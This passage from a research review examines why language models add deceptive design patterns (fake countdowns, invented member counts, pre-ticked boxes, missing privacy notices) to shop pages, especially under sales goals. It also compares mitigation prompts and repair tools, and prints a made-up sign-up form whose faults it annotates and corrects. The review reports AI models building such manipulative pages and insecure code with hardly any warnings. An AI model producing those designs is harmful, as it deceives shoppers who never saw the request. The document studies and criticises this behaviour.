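### What a sales goal changes

Copying from web pages does not easily explain why a sales goal increases the number of deceptive patterns. In the shoe-shop study, the number rose from 8 on the first pages to 101 on the third, and business rules also raised the count in the component study. Real shop pages do not state their owners' targets, so a model that simply reproduced the average shop page should include the average number of patterns from the start.

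The first ten product pages also had no discounts or customer testimonials, although both are common in real shops. The page-copying explanation could still be right if ChatGPT imitated a different kind of page. Much of the short, readable shop code on the web probably comes from programming tutorials, whose authors want to demonstrate a product grid rather than sell products, so a first page based on tutorials would look plain.

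A more flexible version of the training-data explanation accounts for the increase better. A language model predicts text from its context, so its output depends on what usually follows requests like the one it received. On the web, advice to add urgency, scarcity and testimonials often follows questions about selling more. A prompt about disappointing sales would make those tactics more likely even if they were rare in shop pages overall.

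The models' replies support this version. Krauß and colleagues quote Claude recommending "psychology (scarcity, social proof, reciprocity)" to encourage sign-ups. Reciprocity, the tendency to return a favour, is a standard topic in books about persuasion, but one couldn't learn about it from the code of a checkout. Gemini suggested that the shoe shop "Partner with Influencers or Celebrities", which would fit in an article about promoting a business but isn't part of a web page. These replies show that the models had absorbed marketing advice, but not that the advice produced the code, because a model could have learned a page's layout from one source and how to explain layouts from another.

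The influence of marketing advice is harder to separate from pursuit of the goal, because either could lead a model to use more deceptive patterns when the user asks for sales. When Krauß and colleagues asked ChatGPT for entirely new deceptive designs, its answers included "Micro-Sense of Urgency", in which very short timers rush people through trivial decisions. For example, an app might give them five seconds to swipe for a free trial. The researchers judged that the eight proposals partly modified existing patterns but often added a mechanism. So ChatGPT could at least recombine tactics and adapt them to another setting, which goes beyond copying a page. But the researchers had explicitly asked for deception, and the shoe shop's countdowns and discounts were thoroughly conventional.

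There is weak evidence that asking for realism may lead models to add deceptive patterns. The system prompt in the component study told the models to make each component "closely resemble a real-world e-commerce website" and to avoid general placeholder text. Patterns were rarer in the first round of the shoe-shop study, where participants only needed a working page, but the stricter coding in the component study could also explain the difference. A request for realism also cannot explain why business rules raised the count, because the instruction was the same with and without them.

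Preference tuning is consistent with the many bright buttons at baseline. It could also explain the missing privacy notices, since a rater comparing two sign-up forms may not notice something missing from both. However, neither study included an untuned model for comparison, and Chen and colleagues chose their four models from the top of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by human preference.

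### Do human designers use a different mix?

Chen and colleagues found a very different mix of deceptive patterns in their components than in the human-made shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale*. If models copied real shops, they should use the same kinds of pattern in roughly the same proportions. The table adds the third-round pages from the shoe-shop study.

| Strategy | Human-made shops (1,818 instances) | Generated components (1,061) | Generated pages, third round (101) |
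|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 91.0% | 14.0% | 56.4% |
| Interface interference | 5.6% | 63.2% | 29.7% |
| Forced action | 0.3% | 15.7% | 7.9% |
| Obstruction | 1.7% | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Sneaking | 1.4% | 3.5% | 4.0% |

(Chen and colleagues print slightly lower percentages for forced action, obstruction and sneaking in the components. The figures here follow from their counts.)

Chen and colleagues conclude that models are more likely than human designers to steer users through visual presentation. This would be evidence against the idea that models copied these habits from web pages, but only if the two studies could detect the same patterns.

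Mathur and colleagues searched the text of shopping websites for deceptive patterns and explicitly left patterns based on style and colour to future work. They built a crawler, a program that visits websites automatically, to open product pages, add items to the cart and try to reach the checkout, saving the visible text along the way. Software then grouped similar pieces of text, and the researchers searched the groups for deceptive patterns. The crawler also recorded colours, but the grouping ignored them. The researchers described their total as a lower bound.

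They recorded only 25 cases of visual interference, which they found because of the accompanying text. For example, one shop had greyed out the option to decline marketing, which made it look unavailable. They would have missed a bright "Subscribe" button with ordinary wording. A missing privacy notice would have been even harder to find, because a text search only finds text that is on the page.

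Removing the colour codes and missing notices from the component study makes the comparison fairer, but there is still a large gap. Interface interference makes up 46% of the remaining instances, and social engineering only 21%. Some of these instances depend on visual prominence, and the crawl would mostly have missed those too.

The difference would disappear if the crawl had missed about 10,000 instances of other kinds, a little under one for each of the 11,286 shops. Including them would lower social engineering's share of the total in human-made shops from 91% to 14%. By the component study's standard, a single emotive button colour can count as an instance, and many shops have a brightly coloured "Add to cart" button. The crawler used size and colour to help it find that button. The detection method could therefore account for the whole gap, so the comparison does not establish that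 human designers use colour more sparingly than the models do.

The crawl also did not target cancellation pages or the account forms that make up a good part of the component study. Chen and colleagues found 109 instances of forced registration and sign-in, concentrated in components for signing in, creating an account and joining a membership. The crawl, which mostly followed a path from a product to the checkout, found six cases of forced enrolment. The difference between 15.7% and 0.3% is therefore weak evidence about how models and people design the same form.

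The ban on JavaScript in the component study had the opposite effect, because it suppressed some kinds of social engineering. Human-made shops had 393 countdown timers and 313 messages about other visitors' activity, many of which need a script to work. But even without these 706 instances, social engineering makes up 85% of the remaining human total. The most common pattern in the crawl, with 632 instances, was the low-stock message, such as "Only 3 left", which a model can write without a script.

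The models may have written few such messages because they were building components rather than pages. The shoe-shop study is a better comparison because ChatGPT produced whole pages there and could use JavaScript. Social engineering was the most common strategy on the third pages, as in human-made shops. (Chen and colleagues cite the study as finding that interface interference was the most common. That was true of the first pages, but social engineering was clearly more common overall.) Excluding visual prominence and first-place positioning, which a text search would mostly miss, raises the share of social engineering on the third pages from 56% to 73%.

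That is much closer to the 91% in human-made shops, but it doesn't establish that the model was copying web pages. ChatGPT used no social engineering on the first pages and a great deal on the third, so its mix depended heavily on what the participants had asked for. Human-made shops also had more than four countdown timers for every limited-time message without a stated deadline, while ChatGPT wrote 11 limited-time messages and only two timers.

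The difference in timers may come from how shops obtain them. Mathur and colleagues identified 22 outside companies that supply ready-made deceptive patterns, some as plug-ins for the shop platform Shopify. A plug-in can add a countdown when the page runs, so its code may be missing from the copy of the page in a training set. Alternatively, ChatGPT may have written a line of text instead of a timer because text takes less code. In either case, the generated pages resembled advice to create urgency more than the devices shops use to create it.

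### What is common and what is approved of

Social psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms, which are what people usually do, and injunctive norms, which are what people approve of. Fake countdowns are fairly common in online shops, but few people would defend them.

To predict what a shop page contains, a model only needs to learn what is common. But the web also contains a lot of disapproval of deceptive design, including Brignull's catalogue of examples, guidance from regulators and news reports about fines. A model trained on a broad sample of the web has probably learned both the common designs and the disapproval.

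The two kinds of norm tend to appear in different documents. A shop does not label its countdown as fake, while an article criticising the countdown is likely to use words such as "dark pattern" or "manipulative". A request for a checkout page resembles the material around shops, and a request for deceptive designs resembles the critics' articles. This could explain why ChatGPT gave an ethical warning when asked for deceptive designs but hardly ever when asked to increase sales.

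Marketing advice complicates this because it presents many of the tactics favorably. An article on increasing sign-ups may recommend urgency as good practice, so the texts most similar to the user's request can be both common and in favor of the tactics. The models' design rationales in the component study have the same tone. They list as merits of the design that red gradients would "create urgency or excitement to attract clicks and boost sales" and that green would "create a positive association".

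A high baseline rate therefore shows what a model does by default, but finding out whether the same model would describe the result as acceptable requires asking it.

### Can models identify deceptive patterns when asked?

For the bachelor's thesis *Automatically Detecting Deceptive Patterns on Websites*, Hosch (2025) labelled the deceptive patterns on popular websites by hand. Hosch then gave GPT-4o, the main model in the shoe-shop study, the HTML and CSS of each site, together with definitions from the ontology of Gray and colleagues, and asked it which patterns the site used.

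Hosch scored the answers with several measures, including precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of the model's findings that were correct, recall is the share of the actual patterns that it found, and F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

With a simple prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 score of 33.73%. A carefully engineered prompt raised this to 44.63%, well above random guessing but still modest. GPT-4o caught most of the patterns (relatively high recall) but also raised many false alarms (low precision).

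GPT-4o was too ready to find deceptive patterns when asked to look for them. Yet in the shoe-shop study, where participants asked for more sales or sign-ups, it put at least one such pattern on every final page and gave hardly any cautions. It is therefore unlikely that it gave so few warnings because of a general inability to connect web pages with deception.

Hosch also found that, as the code got longer, GPT-4o became unable to work out what the site would look like. In a preliminary test, it misunderstood "positive or negative framing", the entry under which Chen and colleagues listed emotive button colours. In another, it based a classification on the name of a CSS class, a label that the site's programmer chose and visitors never see.

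Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness with a more elaborate system. They had a language model control a browser and work through the data-request process on the data brokers' websites, looking for patterns on a list they supplied. The best version detected several forms of obstruction well, but it had trouble judging how prominent things were on the screen. It also sometimes failed to finish a process, for example when a CAPTCHA blocked it. The researchers concluded that such audits still benefit from human oversight.

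Both studies found that models had trouble judging how a page looks, and visual emphasis is among the most common devices in the pages and components that models generate. Obstruction, which Sun and colleagues' system detected fairly well, is rare in generated components. Trouble detecting a pattern may help explain why models produce it, but it can't be the full explanation. When ChatGPT shrank the competing shoes on one participant's page, it correctly described the visual effect of its own change.

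The answer probably depends on the kind of pattern. An invented customer review is easy to identify as false, so ChatGPT very likely had the relevant information when it wrote one, but the request for sales probably didn't lead it to apply that information. However, a model might not classify a coloured button or a missing notice as deceptive even after careful inspection, and many people wouldn't either.

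When Chen and colleagues instructed two models to avoid deceptive design, the share of affected components fell only from 54.2% to 48.6%, which suggests that the models needed more than a reminder. Their concept of deception may have been narrower than that of the designers who labelled the components, or it may have been right but the models failed to apply it while writing code.

Researchers could separate these possibilities simply by showing each model its own components in a new conversation and asking whether they contain deceptive patterns. If the model flagged the patterns it had just produced, it would be able to recognize them but not be applying that ability when it writes interfaces. If it approved them, the problem would lie in how it classifies designs. Chen and colleagues have published their 1,296 components with the designers' labels, so the test could use those. It would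 also need some ordinary components, because a model that flags everything, as GPT-4o tended to do for Hosch, would appear better at recognizing deceptive patterns than it is.

### The parallel with insecure code

Security flaws are the closest parallel in generated code, and they show a similar split between writing and checking. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 applications that started with code from an AI agent and were at least 90% written by agents. They audited 200 of these that were live on the internet and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, with at least one in 91% of the audited applications.

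Deng and colleagues used AI agents to look for the flaws. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which was also one of the two tools that had built the applications. Its audits followed detailed security instructions, which the people who built the applications may never have supplied. The agents' many reports came down to 2,125 candidate flaws after the team removed duplicates. Another agent and two of the researchers then checked these candidates and confirmed a little over half. Like GPT-4o in Hosch's study, the agents found real problems but also raised many false alarms.

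So the same kind of system can write insecure code and, when asked, find many of the flaws in such code. The auditing models may have been newer than the ones that wrote the applications, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it makes it more believable that a model could produce a deceptive page despite having the information needed to criticise it.

The causes may differ, however. A security hole helps neither the user who requested the application nor their customers, so pursuit of the user's goal doesn't obviously explain it. A fake deadline does help the shop, at least in the short run. Insecure code is good evidence that models can make harmful choices even when no goal favours those choices, but it doesn't show how much a sales goal contributes to deceptive design.

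The best match is with patterns that leave something out. Deng and colleagues found many problems in access control, the checks that stop one user from reading another's data. A model may omit such a check if the developer doesn't ask for it, and may likewise omit a privacy notice that a shop owner doesn't ask for. This can happen without the model having learned a bad habit, since it may have learned only that a form counts as finished without the notice.

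Deng and colleagues sorted the causes of the vulnerabilities into defects of memory, objective and knowledge. These categories describe where the agents went wrong during development. The classification does not trace the errors to particular training documents, so it does not show whether the agents learned them from insecure code on the web.

### Experiments that could decide

The easiest tests would change only the prompts. Researchers could repeat Chen and colleagues' experiment without the sentence asking for a realistic shop. If the baseline rate fell sharply, the request for realism would account for part of the original rate.

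Changing the wording of the goal could help show whether a model is repeating marketing advice or finding its own way to reach the goal. Researchers could ask for "a higher conversion rate" in one prompt and "more people who press this button" in another. Advice learned from marketing texts should have a stronger effect when the prompt uses marketing language. Researchers could also choose a goal that marketers rarely discuss, such as getting customers to pick Tuesday delivery instead of Friday. If the model greyed out Friday or claimed that Tuesday was almost full, that would suggest it was adapting its tactics to the goal rather than repeating sales advice, but not conclusively, because it might be applying general advice about scarcity to delivery days.

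To measure the effect of preference tuning, researchers need versions of the same model from different stages of training. A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text and doesn't reliably follow instructions. Researchers could therefore give every version the opening lines of an HTML file, with a comment describing a checkout for a shoe shop, and have each complete the page several hundred times. In half of the files, the comment would also mention that the owner wants more newsletter sign-ups. Designers would then label the pages without knowing which version had written them.

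If the base model already added countdowns and pre-ticked boxes, pretraining would be enough to explain them. If bright buttons became much more common only after preference tuning, raters' tastes would be a likely cause. The comparison should also include the version trained on example answers but not yet preference-tuned, because those examples may contain web pages with design patterns of their own. A base model may write unfinished pages, which could contain few deceptive patterns only because they have little content. Gemini 1.5 Flash's pages had this problem to some extent in the shoe-shop study.

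A stronger but more expensive experiment would change the training data. Researchers could train several small models on the same text, removing shop pages with deceptive patterns from one, marketing advice from another, and a random selection of the same size from a third as a control. If removing the advice reduced the number of fake deadlines after a sales request, but removing the shop pages did not, that would be good evidence that the advice was the source. They could also remove articles that criticise dark patterns from another model's data. That model might build the same pages as the others but give fewer warnings when asked about them.

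Deciding what to remove would be difficult because a training set has far too many pages for people to check. The researchers would need an automatic detector. If it performed like GPT-4o in Hosch's study, it would throw out many harmless shop pages and leave in some of the bright buttons. The model might then produce fewer deceptive patterns only because it had become worse at building shop pages. Small models may also write such poor web pages that the results would not apply to large models.

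Researchers could also try to trace generated pages back to their sources if the model's training data is public, as it is for the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. If such a model wrote that a shop had sold over 10,000 units, researchers could search the data for that sentence and see whether it appears in shop pages, tutorials or marketing articles. But a phrase like that probably appears in many places, and finding it wouldn't show which copy influenced the model, or whether the model would have written something similar without any of them. Other methods estimate how much an output's probability would have changed if a particular document had been missing from the training data. These methods address causation more directly, but for large models they rely on rough approximations.

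## What reduces deceptive designs in generated pages?

People can try to reduce deceptive patterns without knowing where a model learned them. An owner or provider can change the model's instructions or repair the page afterwards, and a provider can also change the model itself. Researchers have tested the first two approaches.

### Five instructions compared

Chen and colleagues tested instructions in a follow-up to their main study. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had produced the most affected components, and DeepSeek-V3, which had produced the fewest. They chose two component types from the top of their ranking (deal banners and membership sign-ups), two from the middle (featured products and user ratings) and two from the bottom (order tracking and search panels).

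Each model built each component six times under each instruction, which gives 72 components per instruction (2 × 6 × 6). For the baseline and the usability rules, which the main study called user-interest rules, the researchers reused the matching components from that study. They wrote three new instructions:

- A single sentence told the model to avoid "any deceptive or manipulative design patterns".
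- A definition of deception turned the five strategies of the ontology into six prohibitions, such as not hiding information that could influence a decision.
- A list of human values gave 12 rules, based on a framework by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn. They included protecting users' economic interests, ensuring informed consent and helping users feel calm and in control.

| Instruction | Components with a pattern (of 72) | Rate | Gemini (of 36) | DeepSeek (of 36) | Pattern instances |
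|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 39 | 54.2% | 22 | 17 | 69 |
| Usability rules | 41 | 56.9% | 19 | 22 | 73 |
| Avoid deceptive patterns | 35 | 48.6% | 17 | 18 | 57 |
| Definition of deception | 33 | 45.8% | 16 | 17 | 44 |
| Human values | 28 | 38.9% | 11 | 17 | 45 |

(Gemini's first two figures are the totals minus DeepSeek's.)

### Do human values work best?

The values prompt had the lowest count, and Chen and colleagues call it the most effective, but their test across all five conditions found no significant difference (p = 0.21). If the instructions made no difference, counts at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

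Comparing only the values prompt with the baseline gives a fall of 15.3 percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval from a fall of 31 points to a rise of 1. This comparison tends to overstate the effect because it selects the best of four instructions after the results are known.

The whole fall came from Gemini. Its count halved, from 22 to 11, while DeepSeek's was 17 under both prompts:

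(22 − 11) + (17 − 17) = 11 = 39 − 28

For Gemini alone, a simple test gives a p-value of about 0.01. But two models and four instructions allow eight such comparisons with the baseline, and the correction that Chen and colleagues used in their main study would lower the threshold to about 0.006. The values prompt may well work on Gemini, but the test needs to be repeated with more components. The two models may not even respond differently, since a gap this wide between their changes could also be due to chance (p ≈ 0.06).

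The values prompt produced more components without deceptive patterns than the definition prompt did, but the total number of patterns was nearly the same (45 with the values prompt and 44 with the definition prompt). This is because the components that still had patterns had more of them on average with the values prompt.

The two prompts also reduced mostly the same types of deceptive design. Interface interference fell from 43 instances at baseline to 24 with the definition and 26 with the values, and forced action fell from 15 to 6 with both. Social engineering barely changed, with 11 instances at baseline and between 10 and 12 under every other instruction. There were 12 with the definition, even though one of its six rules specifically prohibits exploiting users' biases or their desire to conform.

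The deal banners may explain this. Each condition included 12 of them, and social engineering is concentrated in banners. A model that has to advertise a deal without being given one can easily choose a calmer colour, but it still has to write something about the deal. This limits what the prompts achieved. False urgency is deceptive on almost any definition, but part of the improvement was in button colours and missing privacy notices, which a stricter reader might not have counted as deceptive.

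Another limitation of the experiment is that the new instructions replaced the nine business rules in the system prompt, so no model received both. The case that matters most to a shop is one where the owner asks for more sign-ups through a service with built-in value instructions. The model would then receive both kinds of instruction, and nobody has measured which it would follow.

### Why usability rules can feed the problem

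The usability rules made no clear difference in either experiment, although rules about clear and efficient interfaces sound as if they should protect visitors.

One reason is that the rules concern how easily someone can do something, regardless of whose goal it serves. "Have high visibility of functions" applies to any function, so a model can follow it by making "Join now" enormous. Efficient task execution can be used to justify a pre-ticked box, which saves a click, or leaving out the "No thanks" link, which simplifies the form. In this smaller experiment, the usability condition had more cases of visual prominence than the baseline.

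A rule about informed consent is harder to misapply in this way, because ticking the box on the visitor's behalf defeats its purpose. Chen and colleagues found signs in the design rationales that the models turned the values into specific design choices. The consent rule led to a product card with "View Details" instead of "Buy Now", and the rule about calm led to neutral colours and less crowded layouts. Not all of these changes remove a deception, since a "Buy Now" button on a product card does not mislead visitors.

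Another advantage of the values prompt was its instruction to disclose what information the site collects and who it is shared with, which is close to a direct request for the missing privacy notice. One sentence asking for that notice might have achieved part of the same improvement.

### Repairing the page afterwards

Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Detect, Just Correct*, had a language model rewrite pages that already contained deceptive patterns. They designed the method for visitors, whose browsers could clean up a page before displaying it, much as an ad blocker does. A shop owner could also use it on a generated draft.

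The researchers built 26 pages and page elements by hand. Most contained one or more of seven patterns, including countdown timers, confirmshaming and trick questions (worded to confuse people into choosing the opposite of what they want). A few were fair designs, included to see whether the model would leave them unchanged. The team gave GPT-4o the code of each design with the instruction "Make that less manipulative", then fed the result back for another revision, up to ten times. They ran this process five times per design, which produced 1,300 redesigns.

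They then wrote a longer prompt with 12 rules and produced another 1,300. Both prompts worked best after three rounds. The table covers the designs that were deceptive to begin with.

| Result after three rounds | Short prompt | Prompt with 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| No real change | 13% | 5% |
| Slightly worse | 2% | 1% |
| Seriously damaged | 16% | 3% |

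(The 13% and 2% follow from the paper's other figures. Serious damage includes invented facts and missing essential buttons.)

Chen and colleagues cite only the 45%, which makes the method look less effective than it was. But with the short prompt, GPT-4o also introduced new problems into shop pages. It replaced one deceptive pattern with another when it removed the guilt-inducing wording from a refusal button and then greyed out a button. It also changed a product's size from XXL to XL and invented a subscription that customers could cancel at any time. Only 44% of the fair designs were no worse after three rounds, although the paper describes them as "largely unchanged".

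Most of the 12 rules therefore restrict the repair. The model must not remove buttons, change facts or numbers, add information or reverse the meaning of a statement, and it must leave a page unchanged if the page contains no manipulation. Another rule requires buttons of equal rank to have the same design. With these rules, only one redesign of a fair page was worse than the original.

The improvement from 45% to 72% is probably somewhat inflated. The team derived the rules from mistakes on these 26 designs and then tested them on the same designs. Two authors scored the first batch by consensus, but only one scored the second. The team also demonstrated the longer prompt on elements copied from three commercial websites, including Amazon, and found the results promising, but reported no success rate.

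Repair may be most useful against social engineering, where the instructions in Chen and colleagues' experiment failed. GPT-4o usually removed countdowns, limited-time messages and claims of high demand within two rounds. Models may be better at recognising "Hurry!" as manipulative in a finished banner than at leaving it out when they write one, although the two studies used different models and pages. However, the model can't check a shop's stock or calendar, so it may delete a true deadline along with the false ones.

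This method can't fix some faults. The rule against adding information prevents the model from supplying a privacy notice. Schäfer and colleagues excluded forced action, obstruction and sneaking from their tests because changing a page's HTML often can't remove them. For example, rewriting a form won't let people order without an account if the shop's server requires one.

### A repair tool for live websites

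*What You See Is Not What AI Gets* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces a more elaborate tool called DPAgent, which looks for patterns that threaten privacy and changes the page before the visitor sees it. The researchers ran it on 40 websites and had five experts label the 418 screenshots it collected.

The experts found 282 instances of deceptive patterns. DPAgent correctly identified 243 of them and repaired 218, or 77% of the total. The 77% is not comparable with the 72% for GPT-4o, because "repaired" covers more than changes to the deceptive design, such as removing an ad or evening out two buttons. It also includes displaying a warning or highlighting an important link, which leaves the deceptive design in place.

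The mix of patterns also differs from that in generated shops. Of the 282 instances, 106 were disguised advertisements, which rarely appear on a small shop's own checkout, and only eight were preselected options. DPAgent was weaker at detecting preselected options, with an F1 score of 57% compared with 82% overall.

In a larger test on 485 popular websites, DPAgent found patterns on 167 homepages and could not repair 47 of them, a failure rate of 28%. Shi and colleagues conclude that more than 90% of the patterns can be repaired, but they divide the 47 by all 485 sites, including those with no detected pattern to repair. Complicated HTML was the usual cause of failure. Freshly generated pages may be easier to repair, since their code is usually short and in one file, but the researchers did not test repairs on any.

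### What could providers do?

Owners who don't notice a deceptive pattern are unlikely to write a prompt against it or run a repair tool. Chen and colleagues therefore direct most of their proposals at the companies that provide the models.

Researchers have suggested adding values such as autonomy, transparency and privacy to every request for an interface. This would take little effort and would cover requests from people who have never heard of dark patterns. The main evidence is the researchers' own experiment, in which the benefit was uncertain for Gemini and absent for DeepSeek. A provider could test this on its own models before relying on it, preferably with prompts that include a sales target.

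A provider could also write these values into its model specification, a document that describes how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. The specification would need to protect people outside the conversation, because a rule against deceiving the user protects the owner who typed the request, while the fake deadline deceives her customers. The system prompt in Chen and colleagues' experiment blurs this distinction by using "user" at the start for the person who describes the component and "users" in the value rules mostly for the people who will shop on the site. A model that took "users" in those rules to mean the person making the request could follow every rule and still work against the customers.

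Another proposal is to warn people when they request a risky component and give them a checklist for it. Chen and colleagues name deal banners, membership sign-ups, membership cancellations and account creation as risky. In their main study, a warning on all four types would have been justified for 259 of 288 components (90%). It would have missed 344 of the 603 affected components, which were of other types. Warning about more types would catch more patterns but raise more false alarms, and people tend to dismiss a message that appears every time.

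The researchers also want models to explain the reason for each element beside it and to walk the owner through when it appears. This would help an owner who doesn't realise that a form will pop up over a full cart. But for the shoe shop, ChatGPT's replies already described urgency and scarcity as ways to increase sales, and most participants were happy with the result. An explanation that presents pressure as good design may even reassure the owner. It might be more useful for the model to list every fact it made up, every option it preselected and every point where a visitor can't go back. The owner could check that list without knowing any theory of deception.

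A more drastic option is to remove knowledge of manipulation from the models, for instance by filtering it out of their training data. A model that had never learned about false urgency would presumably use it less. However, models need the same knowledge to repair manipulative designs. The instruction "Make that less manipulative" doesn't define manipulation, so GPT-4o had to rely on its own understanding of the concept. The knowledge also helps with honest design. In one test, GPT-4o moved subscription terms that had appeared only after a click to where everyone would see them, which requires some grasp of what people overlook.

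Removing a model's knowledge of deceptive designs would probably make it worse at detecting them too, though perhaps not completely unable to, because a prompt can supply definitions and examples, as DPAgent's does. Removing that knowledge also would not add a privacy notice to a page that lacks one.

Schäfer and colleagues mention a related idea, "self-destructing" models, which developers design to resist being adapted to harmful tasks. This design addresses deliberate misuse, so it would not have affected the shoe-shop participants, who used an ordinary chatbot for an ordinary task.

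An approach with fewer drawbacks would be to keep the model's knowledge of deceptive designs but train it to use that knowledge differently, by rewarding honest sales pages and penalising invented claims. Neither of the main studies tested this.

### One sign-up form, fault by fault

Suppose the owner of the shoe shop asks for a membership form and receives the code below. The example is made up, but most of its faults resemble ones that Krauß and colleagues or Chen and colleagues recorded. According to the model's accompanying rationale, the form opens over the shopping cart when a non-member tries to check out.

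```html
<form class="overlay">
  <h2>Join today: 20% off ends soon!</h2>
  <p>Over 10,000 members already save with us.</p>
  <input type="text" placeholder="Full name" required>
  <input type="email" placeholder="Email address" required>
  <label class="small-grey">
    <input type="checkbox" checked>
    Email me offers (untick if you don't like saving money)
  </label>
  <button class="orange">Join now</button>
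</form>
```

| Part of the form | Fault | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the cart and has no exit | Visitors must join before they can pay for their shoes | Add a close button and a "Continue as guest" button |
| "20% off ends soon!" | Gives no end date, and the discount may not exist | State the real discount and its last day, or delete the line |
| "Over 10,000 members" | The model invented the number | Delete it unless the owner has a true figure |
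| Required full name | The shop doesn't need it to send offers | Remove the field or make it optional |
| No privacy notice | Visitors can't tell what the shop will do with their details | Explain the use in a sentence and link to the privacy policy |
| Ticked box in small grey type | Visitors who overlook it get the mailings | Delete `checked` and use normal text |
| "untick if you don't like saving money" | Shames people for refusing | Write "Email me offers" |
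| Orange "Join now" button | Draws visitors towards joining when they came to pay | Give both choices the same design |

A corrected version could look like this:

```html
<form class="dialog">
  <button type="button">Close</button>
  <h2>Would you like to become a member?</h2>
  <label>Email address <input type="email" required></label>
  <p>We use your address to manage your membership.
     <a href="/privacy">Privacy policy</a></p>
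  <label><input type="checkbox"> Email me offers</label>
  <button class="standard">Join</button>
  <button type="button" class="standard">Continue as guest</button>
</form>
```

The owner can fix the tick, the shaming and the button colours without knowing anything more about the shop. Schäfer and colleagues' longer prompt would probably fix the shaming and the false deadline, since GPT-4o removed both reliably in their tests. It would not add the privacy notice or the guest button, because its rules prohibit adding information or functions.

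The owner has to find out what the shop does with the addresses before writing the privacy notice, or the new sentence could be false, like the old deadline. Changing this file isn't enough to make the guest button work, because the rest of the checkout must also accept orders from people who haven't joined.

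## Could generated pages spread these patterns further than human copying did?

An owner who fixes a deceptive sign-up form protects only that shop's customers. How much generated code affects online shopping as a whole depends on how many owners publish such forms without fixing them, and on whether their shops would have had the same patterns anyway. Deceptive patterns were spreading from site to site long before language models could write code.

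### How the patterns spread before

Deceptive patterns can spread through copycat design, Brignull's name for copying what seems to work on successful sites. They can also spread through a design system, a shared collection of ready-made buttons, forms and layouts. If its standard dialog has a bright "Accept" and a pale "Decline", everyone who builds with it repeats that choice by default. Krauß and colleagues mention both routes and describe language models as a new one. *Dark Patterns at Scale* describes companies that spread patterns in much the same way by supplying shops with ready-made countdowns.

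Shin and colleagues point out that Bootstrap and Tailwind CSS, two widely used frameworks for styling web pages, had already made sites look more alike. But a team that adopts a framework knows it is doing so, and human designers often adjust what they borrow. Someone who describes a site to a language model may believe that any design is possible and still get the usual layout.

Human copying also required a person to look at the pattern and choose it, although this was a weak safeguard. Krauß and colleagues cite research by Nelissen and Funk in which designers who ignored harmful side effects pointed to inflexible clients or a duty to follow their employer's instructions. Still, a designer who recognises a trick can refuse to copy it, which a shop owner can't do without noticing the trick in the generated code.

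### Why people accept the defaults

Vibe coding means building software by describing it to a model, often without reading the code. Shin and colleagues reviewed 13 academic papers and 50 blog posts, forum threads and similar sources to find out how vibe coding might make websites more alike. Their lead author also spent a week building websites with six tools, including ChatGPT's Canvas, Lovable, v0 and Replit.

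Shin and colleagues describe a "good enough" trap, in which users find it easiest to keep the page that a tool first generates. The user starts with a loose description, and the model decides the rest, including the layout, the colours and much of the content. The page looks finished, and seeing this first plausible design tends to limit what the user goes on to imagine, an effect known as design fixation. People without training may also doubt their own judgement when the page looks professional, and any change could break code that they can't repair.

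Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding in Software Development*, write that people often accept generated code because of how it behaves, without reading all of it. An owner who checks a page this way would notice a cart that adds up wrongly, but could easily miss a pre-ticked newsletter box or a fake countdown that runs smoothly. *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) raises the same problem for visitors with disabilities, since the people generating a page may neither inspect the code nor know how to ask for an accessible page.

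The tools also differ in how much they explain. In the walkthroughs by Shin and colleagues, ChatGPT's Canvas gave only a one-line overview after producing the page, which leaves little room to mention a pre-ticked box. Lovable showed a plan before building the page and a longer description afterwards. Replit asked for a specification if the prompt was too short, which at least gives the owner a chance to say whether the shop has an offer to advertise.

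This account is plausible, but Shin and colleagues did not measure how often people accept a default or how similar the resulting sites are, and they focused on style and culture rather than deception. The shoe-shop study supports the account more directly, because most participants were satisfied with their pages, but it had only 20 participants and the shop was imaginary.

Some evidence also suggests that generated pages vary. Irmak (2026), in *Design and Development of a Framework for Evaluating AI-Generated User Interfaces*, cites studies in which identical prompts led to substantially different layouts, even when researchers used the same tool repeatedly. But pages with different layouts can still share a deceptive pattern, such as a pre-ticked box. And if models did converge on the minimalist style that Shin and colleagues describe, generated shops might have fewer flashing badges than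 human-made ones.

### How many people build sites this way?

Deng and colleagues write that AI agents such as Claude Code and Lovable have attracted "millions of users", but don't give separate figures for each. Harvv's *The Lovable Friction Tax* (2026) reports 8 million users for Lovable alone. That number is second-hand, and Harvv, which offers audits of landing pages, has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. Neither source gives a figure for v0 or Replit, and reliable public figures for these builders are hard to find.

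Even with an exact count of users, we could not tell how many shops they had opened, because some people create an account and build nothing, and others make a tool that only they use. In the 266 sources that Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed, reports of prototypes were more common than reports of software in regular use. Interface work came up more often than data work, but the reviewers call the evidence on types of task sparse. The most useful figure would be the number of live checkouts that a model wrote and nobody revised, but no one appears to have counted them.

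### One generator behind many shops

The best evidence that one generator can put the same fault on many sites comes from security. In 2025, a public vulnerability record described sites made with Lovable whose databases had inadequate rules about who could read which records, so attackers could read users' data without logging in. According to *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools* (2026), the flaw exposed data in more than 170 applications. The owners of those applications had not copied one another, and probably few of them knew the rules existed.

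A pre-ticked box could spread in the same way, without the owners visiting each other's shops or believing that the box increased sign-ups. People copy a pattern only if it looks successful, but a generated default can spread even if it doesn't increase sales.

Owners may also leave a default alone when changing it would help them. Harvv's *Vibecode Friction Tax* describes public sites made with such builders that were apparently meant to attract paid advertising traffic but lacked the code to measure clicks from Facebook ads. This is weak evidence, given Harvv's interest and because the owners may never have bought any ads. If it is right, it also shows that an unchanged default can benefit visitors, since these sites didn't track them for Facebook.

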